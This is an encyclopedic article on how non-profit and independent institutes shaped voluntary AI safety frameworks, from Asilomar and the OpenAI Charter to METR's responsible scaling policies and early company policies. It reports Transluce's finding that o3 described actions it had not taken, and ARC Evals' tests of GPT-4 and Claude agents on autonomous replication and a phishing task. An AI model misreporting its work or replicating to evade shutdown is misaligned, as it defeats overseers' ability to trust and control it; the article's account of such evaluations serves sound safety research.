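# Non-profit and independent research institutes in the making of voluntary AI safety frameworks

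## Who writes voluntary AI safety frameworks

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its own models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. No law required these documents when companies first adopted them. Most of the companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

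AI companies publish voluntary safety frameworks under their own names, but much of the content came from outside the companies. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed in September of that year. Other outside groups have since written testing standards, graded the published frameworks and examined models before release. Some of these groups depend on funding from AI developers, while others refuse it.

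### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties further training or release to such protections.

The reasoning begins with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe, such as someone with an ordinary science degree using the model to make a weapon. Anthropic derived a capability threshold from that path, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations then show how close a model is to the threshold. They have to draw out everything the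 model can do, because a test that isn't thorough makes a model look safer than it is.

A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. The first protects its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft by criminal gangs, terrorist groups or corporate spies. The second limits how the model can be used. The company trains it to refuse dangerous requests, monitors its output, and hires testers to try to get around both measures. The limits on use depend on security because a thief who has the weights can run the model without those limits. If the safeguards are not ready, a halting condition applies and the company holds back release or stops training. Internal governance determines who in the company makes these decisions and who checks them.

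In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and counted how many contained each part.

| Part of the framework | Content | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and misuse | 12 |
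| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests meant to reveal a model's full ability | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the document | 12 |

This count includes any company that wrote something on the subject, which is a low bar. All twelve companies have a passage on accountability, but METR's category includes companies that only say they intend to set up oversight. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

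An important difference between the frameworks is whether their halting conditions cover development as well as release. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its "High" threshold, and already during development at its "Critical" threshold. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions for holding back a release, but METR found none in their frameworks for stopping development, so these companies could keep a dangerous model and continue improving it internally.

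The companies also disagree about which risks a framework should cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Cohere, which sells to businesses, writes mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code.

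### The organisations and who pays for them

Nearly all the outside bodies are non-profits, so it is more useful to sort them by their relation to the developers.

METR is one of the evaluation non-profits, whose main work is testing. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American tax category for charities, according to METR's *Privacy Notice*. Donations pay for most of its work, supplemented by a small contract with the European AI Office. Its named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the British government's AI Security Institute, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models.

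Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, is also a 501(c)(3) non-profit, according to its *Governance* page. It relies mainly on philanthropy. In a fundraising appeal, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to raise that share.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests AI models for knowledge of dangerous biology. It asks developers to cover the cost of some tests and takes no money for others, and its public reports disclose which. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended about $1.4 million over three years for SecureBio's biosecurity research. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the developer OpenAI, has granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's disease-detection arm, which has separate leadership and budgets from the team that tests models.

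FAR.AI, another 501(c)(3), had the same concern as METR but adopted a different rule. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI explains that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies. It caps that income at 10% of its revenue.

Raters and campaigners are further removed from the developers and mostly work from what the companies publish. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, scores company frameworks. A write-up on Manifund, a charitable funding site, describes it as a small group seeking grants, whose executive director had drawn no salary and lived on other grants. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also grades the companies.

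The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business associations. According to its *Our mission* page, member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3) that companies help fund and govern. Its first multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and it now receives both philanthropic money and unrestricted corporate gifts. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Its *Annual Report 2025* names a research director at Apple as chair of the board.

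Finally, some non-profits train models themselves, so a framework could apply to them. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a 501(c)(3) that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. GeekWire reported that it receives major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen entity. The US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science, and the chipmaker NVIDIA added $77 million. Google is giving about $5 million more for a climate model, according to Bishop (2026), *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*. NVIDIA and Google's AI laboratory both publish their own safety frameworks.

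Government institutes differ from private ones in their funding, accountability and legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and answers to Parliament through ministers, and the state can turn its advice into law. A private body answers to its board and donors, and it can make a developer do only what the developer has agreed to. Money and staff still move between the two. The British institute helps to fund METR, and Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, previously led the American government's counterpart to the British institute.

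### Drafting, convening, grading and verifying

"Involvement" in a safety framework can mean four different jobs, and most of the bodies above do more than one.

Drafting means writing the rule or template that others adopt. METR did this in 2023, when it prototyped scaling safeguards to measured capabilities. It now also assesses the companies that adopted this approach. An organization that assesses how others apply its own framework knows the text especially well, but also has some stake in the framework appearing successful.

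Convening means getting separate parties to endorse one text. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations. In December 2025 the forum issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In September 2026 it issued an open letter, with more than 200 signatories, asking frontier companies to bring independent evaluators inside their organisations. Transluce also tests models. Before OpenAI released o3, Transluce found that o3's responses tended to describe actions for the user that the model had not taken.

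SaferAI grades the frameworks that companies publish. It scored them against 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), on a scale from 0% for a principle that a company never mentions to 100% for exemplary implementation. SaferAI also works on standards for AI risk management, so it helps draft the kind of rules it grades companies against.

Verification means finding out what a company or its model actually does, and a well-written document is not evidence of that. SecureBio does part of this work by testing unreleased models. Its tests can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether the company followed its own procedure in deciding to release the model. SecureBio also co-developed AEF-1, the standard that its tests are supposed to meet.

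### What independence consists of

An evaluator is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer cannot skew its findings. A developer can skew them in at least five ways, and an evaluator can be well protected against one but exposed to another.

Money is the most visible source of influence on these institutes. Its influence depends on who pays, how much of the budget comes from that payer, and whether the payer could stop after an unwelcome result. SecureBio refuses funding that is contingent on its findings. This prevents a funder from paying for a particular result, but the hope of another contract may still influence an evaluator. Free access to models is also a form of funding, since a group like METR would otherwise have to buy it.

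Governance concerns who appoints the leadership and sets the agenda. The Frontier Model Forum's members oversee it directly. Partnership on AI keeps its directors out of decisions about the substance of individual projects, which gives its staff some independence from the companies on the board.

Institute staff have ties to AI developers that budgets don't show, including past employment, friendships, shares, and the prospect of a better-paid job. Transluce employs former Google DeepMind scientists, and it would be hard to find people with the right skills who had no connection to a developer. Staff also leave institutes for developers. In March 2026, Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft, GeekWire reported.

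AI companies decide how much access evaluators get to their models. SecureBio requests versions without safety filters so that it can measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed. It can't require companies to provide them, but it reports publicly when its access was too limited. METR also depends on companies for access, despite its strict rule on money.

Editorial control covers the choice of methods, the wording of conclusions and the decision to publish. SecureBio lets a developer mark confidential business information before publication but does not let it remove unfavourable results. FAR.AI accepts non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models, but it refuses terms that would stop it from discussing models already on the market. Both accounts come from the organisations themselves, and a stated policy is weaker evidence of editorial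 control than a published report that the developer did not welcome.

Non-profit status means that no owner may take the surplus, but it does not establish that an organization is independent of industry. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, yet its fees come entirely from its member companies, which also fill its board. Ai2 is a non-profit too, and it competes with Microsoft for researchers and builds models with money from NVIDIA.

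### Why developers accept outside drafts

In 2023, nobody could have stopped a company from writing its framework alone. Companies' reasons for borrowing from outsiders are partly inferred, but the benefits are fairly clear.

Few people have the expertise to test whether a model can help with dangerous virology, which requires knowing which laboratory problems are hard and what a good answer looks like. SecureBio built a test of 322 questions on such problems, with original micrographs and photographs. *Latest from the FMF* lists it among the Frontier Model Forum's completed grant projects. Several developers can use the same test without each assembling its own panel of virologists.

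Involving an outside institute also gives a company credibility, because readers discount what a company reports about its own product. Transluce calls self-assessment a conflict of interest and argues that developers should not "grade their own homework". Outside involvement helps only if the institute was free to write something damaging, so a developer that wants more credibility has to give up more control.

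Rivalry is another reason, because safeguards take money and time, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a very high level of security for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must take this on together. A template from a third party lets competitors move towards similar terms without adopting a rival's document. The Frontier Model Forum offers them a venue of their own for this. Its *Publications* page lists papers on the components of frameworks (November 2024) and on thresholds (February 2025), as well as an information-sharing agreement (March 2025).

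California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define risk tiers by what models can do. Companies that already had written thresholds and evaluations had less to change. METR and Transluce both do contract work for the European AI Office, so developers have some reason to treat the two organizations' drafts as a hint of what regulators may ask for next.

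## 2016 to 2022: principles, charters and partnerships

Non-profits were trying to set norms for AI developers years before anyone wrote down a capability threshold. In September 2016 a group of technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, to work out good practice with academics and civil society groups. The Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and executives in January 2017 to agree on a list of principles. In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a charter for its own conduct. These efforts involved a small circle of people. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, attended the 2017 conference, sat on the Partnership's inaugural board and worked at OpenAI.

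### The Asilomar Principles

At its conference in Asilomar, California, the Future of Life Institute wanted to find out whether people in the field shared a vision for AI. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, collected a long list of views on how to manage it, and merged overlapping views to produce a draft list of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the new draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

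A principle failed if slightly more than a tenth of the participants disliked it, which was a demanding threshold for such a varied group. The institute's list of *Participants & Attendees Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) includes Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Jack Clark of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Elon Musk. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also attended, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division. A rule requiring laboratories to stop work under a stated condition would have given somebody a reason to object, so the method probably favoured loose wording.

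The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are loosely worded. Nineteen of the 23 use the word "should" and three use "must". Under principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under principle 21, which is closest to the later company frameworks, developers must plan for catastrophic risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact, but the principle includes no method for estimating that impact.

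Anyone could sign through a form on the institute's website. The institute reports signatures from 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, while the counter on the same page shows 5,720. People signed as individuals, so an executive's signature did not commit the company. In the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said they hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

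Signatories did not always agree on what a principle meant. Principle 19 is a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told the institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply superhuman AI was close. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same principle as a reason to assume AI would become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that.

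An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a resolution that would declare the Legislature's support for all 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. Such a declaration would not impose any requirements on developers.

### The Partnership on AI

Unlike Asilomar, which was a conference whose principles people could sign, the Partnership on AI was an organization with a budget and a staff. Its members included the companies whose conduct was at issue.

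Apple joined the other founding companies in January 2017, when the Partnership announced its inaugural board. The announcement, which MacDailyNews reproduced in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), named six directors from companies and six independent ones. The independent directors came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a scientific association for AI research, and OpenAI. OpenAI was an odd choice for an independent seat. It was a non-profit, but it was also building AI, and its supporters included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Microsoft and Amazon already had their own directors on the board. Five of the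 twelve directors had also been on the list for Asilomar.

Neither side can outvote the other on an evenly split board. The six founding companies' seats were also secure. Each company still had its own representative in 2018, according to *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*.

The companies paid their unrestricted gifts as membership dues, according to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Partnership still receives philanthropic money, including $500,000 in May 2026 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund (Partnership on AI, 2026).

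By October 2020 the Partnership on AI had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, as VentureBeat reported in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). One of them was Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that had joined about a year earlier. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step, and that governments had to add binding safeguards and enforce existing ones.

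Access Now resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020. In its letter, it described an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to the content of the Partnership's work, rejecting approaches based on ethics or risk management. It wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that allow mass surveillance. It saw no prospect that the Partnership's publications would come to match these positions.

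The Partnership's members would have found it hard to agree on facial recognition, for example. Amazon and Microsoft were among the technology's best-known vendors, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported efforts to ban it. The Partnership published an educational resource about it but took no position. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police in June 2020, but they announced this during mass protests, and VentureBeat did not connect it with anything the Partnership had done.

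Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said it decided case by case whether to take a position, depending on where it could have the most effect. It had taken a firm position against algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, where courts use software to help decide whom to release. As evidence of progress with companies, Lyons pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced some members, but she declined to name them.

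Access Now's complaint that the publications were not useful to it partly reflects a policy disagreement, since a group that wants a ban will be unhappy with any body that includes the vendors. Its complaint about influence is stronger. Lyons herself expected it would take more time to "meaningfully move the needle", and outsiders could not check the successes she mentioned without the companies' names. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

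### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI wrote its Charter as a set of rules for itself. It described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

In the Charter's best-known promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that developers close to AGI would compete so hard that they had no time for safety precautions. The parties would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical condition for acting might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

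The Charter's commitment is much more concrete than anything from Asilomar. It specifies an action that would require a sacrifice from OpenAI, and it gives a rough probability, though only as an example of a condition that might apply. But OpenAI would have had to decide both that a competitor was winning and that the competitor deserved to win. The Charter has no test for either and does not name a person or body to make the judgement.

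The promise also depended on a rival's progress, not on dangers in OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI was ahead, or if the leading project looked careless, the promise did not apply. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, which would leave outsiders with less to judge it by.

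### OpenAI's change of legal form

Outsiders could not enforce the Charter, so its effect depended on who controlled OpenAI. The founders had incorporated OpenAI as a Delaware non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control.

That board used the non-profit's complete legal control to dismiss Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but it could not enforce the decision. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

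In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) argued for a new structure. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, would run the business, and its success would fund the non-profit's charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of non-profit control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general had standing to object because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

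OpenAI completed a revised version in October 2025. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the non-profit appoints the new company's directors while it holds a special class of shares. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Two state governments thus provided some of what the Charter lacked, including a named body with the power to stop a release and officials entitled to ask about it.

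OpenAI's agreement with California commits the new company to publishing the Charter. Delaware's version is stronger, committing the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but noted that the promise to stop and assist isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. The campaign added that the same people sat on both boards, with one exception at the time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

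In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that did not include the Charter's promise. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing these five as the principles that guide its work, though the Charter remains on its website.

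OpenAI's legal form has survived so far. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins, but only because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

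In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three companies resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. OpenAI's safety committee could challenge that conclusion by using its formal power to hold back a profitable model, but the events of 2023 give little reason to expect that its members would want to.

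### No trigger, no action, no check

The Asilomar principles lacked the detail needed to apply them or check compliance. Principle 22, for example, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. It contains no measurement that would settle whether this covers a model that can speed up the work of building the next one. It also does not specify the measures, which could mean anything from locking the model away to holding an extra meeting. Nobody outside the laboratory was responsible for checking whether it had taken them.

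The Partnership on AI could in theory have checked the companies, since it had staff and regular contact with them, but it had no agreed rule to apply. OpenAI's Charter did specify an action, but OpenAI would have judged for itself whether it was time to take it.

Part of the reason was technical. A trigger needs a measurement, and in 2018 there were no established tests of whether a model could help someone do something catastrophic. Altman recalls in *Our principles* that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it wasn't sure how this would affect society. He now calls that worry misplaced. At the time OpenAI had no threshold to test GPT-2 against, so it could not say what result would have justified holding the model back or shown that it was safe to release.

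Better models made such tests possible and more urgent. Companies kept making broad pledges, including a set at the White House in July 2023, but that year METR's staff began working on a rule based on test results.

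## 2023: an evaluation non-profit proposes responsible scaling policies

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. Beth Barnes ran the project, with advice from Paul Christiano, who headed ARC, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. On its early home page, ARC Evals called the work experimental and said it hadn't yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. By May 2024, three leading AI companies had published policies with the structure ARC Evals proposed.

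### Tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals concentrated on autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team thought it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage from a system that could do this and also resist being shut down. If a model clearly couldn't replicate in this way, that could form part of a simple argument that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

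OpenAI let ARC try several versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. In its system card, a document about the model's risks and tests, OpenAI noted that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of ARC's choosing). This left a gap in the tests, since anyone who stole the model could fine-tune it. ARC also tested Anthropic's model Claude, and METR dates its public update on both sets of tests to 17 March.

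The researchers gave the model a task and the means to run code and control a web browser. The model proposed an action, the researchers carried it out and reported the result, and the model proposed another. The researchers simulated any action that might cause real-world harm. If the model tried to email a stranger, for example, a researcher received the message and replied as the stranger.

In its first public report, ARC Evals described four agents, each combining GPT-4 or Claude with software that let the model act on a computer. The agents attempted 12 tasks, from searching files for a password to fine-tuning another language model, and completed only the easiest. One task was to steal a student's university login with a fake email. A GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's site.

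ARC Evals chose the tasks so that an agent that failed several of them would be unlikely to manage replication, but passing them all would not prove that it could. The team also warned that better software or further training might improve the same models' performance, and it had some evidence for this. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training was meant to make it more helpful and harmless, not better at replication. A company that relied on such tests would have to repeat them and leave some room for error.

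### The choice to work with developers

On its home page, ARC Evals said that it did not advocate "faster" or "slower" AI progress and wanted to assess the risks accurately. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access that no law required them to grant, so it depended on their goodwill. But it also wrote on its home page that if a model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it could not be left to the company alone.

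ARC Evals was already considering safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily, perhaps with certification for those that complied. A developer whose model could replicate itself might have to protect it against theft, monitor its actions, and make sure it behaved as its users and developers intended. ARC Evals wasn't yet sure it would go ahead with the standards.

On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become a separate non-profit, according to METR's list of updates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the same day. A week later ARC Evals published a general account of what such a policy should contain. ARC had kept the project largely apart from its other work, and the split was complete by December, when ARC Evals renamed itself METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

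The first company policy therefore appeared before the public template, but when Anthropic announced the policy, it recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired it. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing. Karnofsky spent months that year trying to get companies to adopt these policies. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

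### From a named danger to a halt

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy (RSP) as one that sets out what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue releasing or improving its models. "Scaling" covers any gain in ability, including gains from better tools or prompts, so the policy would still apply if a company improved a model without making it larger.

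The developer first names a danger. One of METR's examples is a model that guides a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Someone with enough biological training could probably build one already, so the worry is that the model would make that expertise widely available.

ARC Evals suggested a capability threshold for biological weapons, which a model would cross if its help let most people with a life sciences degree do about as well as people with specialised doctorates do without it. Researchers can test for this by giving the model to one group of novices, withholding it from another, and comparing the results, although no laboratory experiment can measure the chance of an attack.

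The developer then tests its models on a schedule. It needs to raise a warning while a model is still somewhat below the threshold, because the model may improve a good deal before the next test.

The developer also has to decide in advance which safeguards a model above the threshold would need. For biological weapons, METR listed security against theft of the weights and limits on use by the developer's own staff as well as its customers.

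Without reliable limits on use, the developer can't deploy the model at all, even internally. If its security is inadequate, it protects the weights as well as it can and stops developing further models with that ability until its security has improved. METR thought that some possible abilities, such as the power to cause human extinction, might call for protections that nobody yet knew how to build. In that case, a policy could commit the company to pause indefinitely.

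METR wanted outsiders to be able to check all this, criticise the policy, and see that the company did not change it in a rush. It also hoped that the conditional form would attract people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who expected catastrophe could support a rule that would stop development when the tests showed danger, and someone who thought the fears overblown could accept the same rule, expecting it never to be triggered. They would still have to agree on the tests, and a pessimist has good reason to want a much lower threshold than an optimist.

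### A worked example: test frequency and safety margin

In its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would be needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that its tests would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began.

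As an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 1,200 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin puts the alarm at 200 units. In the worst case, a test just short of the alarm, say at 190 units, finds nothing, and the model then grows until the next test is due.

| Test after every | Margin | Alarm at | Last test without an alarm | Next test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x increase | 6x | 200 | 190 | 760 | Alarm in time |
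| 10x increase | 6x | 200 | 190 | 1,900 | Model passes 1,200 unnoticed |
| 4x increase | 3x | 400 | 390 | 1,560 | Model passes 1,200 unnoticed |
| 2x increase | 3x | 400 | 390 | 780 | Alarm in time |

In general, if the danger begins at *T*, the margin is *m* and the company tests after every *k*-fold increase, the alarm is at *T*/*m*. A model just below the alarm at one test can reach almost *k* × *T*/*m* by the next. This stays below *T* as long as *k* is no larger than *m*. A company can therefore test less often if it sets its alarm lower, but it will get more false alarms.

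Anthropic's margin was one and a half times its interval. The difference allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests, which could take a long time, but it also had to cover any error in the tests. An error by a factor of two is more than enough to defeat the schedule in the first row. Suppose the testers bring out so little of the model's ability that it performs like a model with half its effective compute. A warning that should come at 200 units now comes at 400. A test at 390 gives no warning, the next test comes at 1,560, and the model passes the danger point in between.

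Models can also improve without a large training run, through fine-tuning or better tools, so Anthropic promised to test every three months as well. But the arithmetic works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with compute and the company knows roughly where the danger begins. In 2023 nobody had located that point for biological weapons or autonomous replication. Anthropic acknowledged that the field of designing such evaluations was young and that it was impossible to put a true upper bound on what a model could do.

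### The first three company policies

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies kept the basic sequence of thresholds, repeated tests and safeguards but differed on what would make them stop.

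| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy and replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
| Scale | AI safety levels, each with its own safeguards | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each category | "Critical capability levels" in each area |
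| Planned tests | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Halt to development | Training pauses if security for the next level is not ready | No further development if risk is still critical after safeguards | Hold on release or development, or additional measures such as more precise tests |

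Anthropic's version was the closest to METR's. It modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but this knowledge was too unreliable to be of much practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded on half of a set of autonomy tasks that Anthropic had developed in consultation with ARC Evals. Anthropic ruled out using other companies' models as the baseline for misuse, since every developer could otherwise excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's.

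Anthropic also described the halt in more detail than METR had. If a test triggered a warning and the security measures for the next level were not in place, the company would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and built the required security. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down access to the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

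Anthropic might instead conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue. False alarms do need some such remedy, but the company that wanted to resume training would also decide whether the alarm was false. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its mission. METR's proposal had called for ways to let outsiders verify compliance, but most of the checks in Anthropic's first version were internal. A designated staff member would report to the board and the trust every quarter. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, describing the 2024 version as "more flexible and nuanced", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

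Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI scored each model's risk twice, once before safeguards and once after. A model that could help a biology undergraduate make a known weapon would count as high risk before safeguards. OpenAI could release it if refusals and monitoring brought the score down to medium. The framework also committed OpenAI to matching its security to the score before safeguards, since limits on use would not restrict someone who stole the model.

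OpenAI's rule on development was looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI could keep improving a model that remained at high risk after safeguards, and would stop only if the risk was critical. For cyberattacks, critical meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help, or could plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described such thresholds as alarmingly high and called for a stronger commitment to outside evaluation.

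Unlike METR's five components, OpenAI's framework included a standing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios that the field needed to "have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Managers would still make the final decisions. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the members of the safety advisory group and could override its advice, though the board could overrule him.

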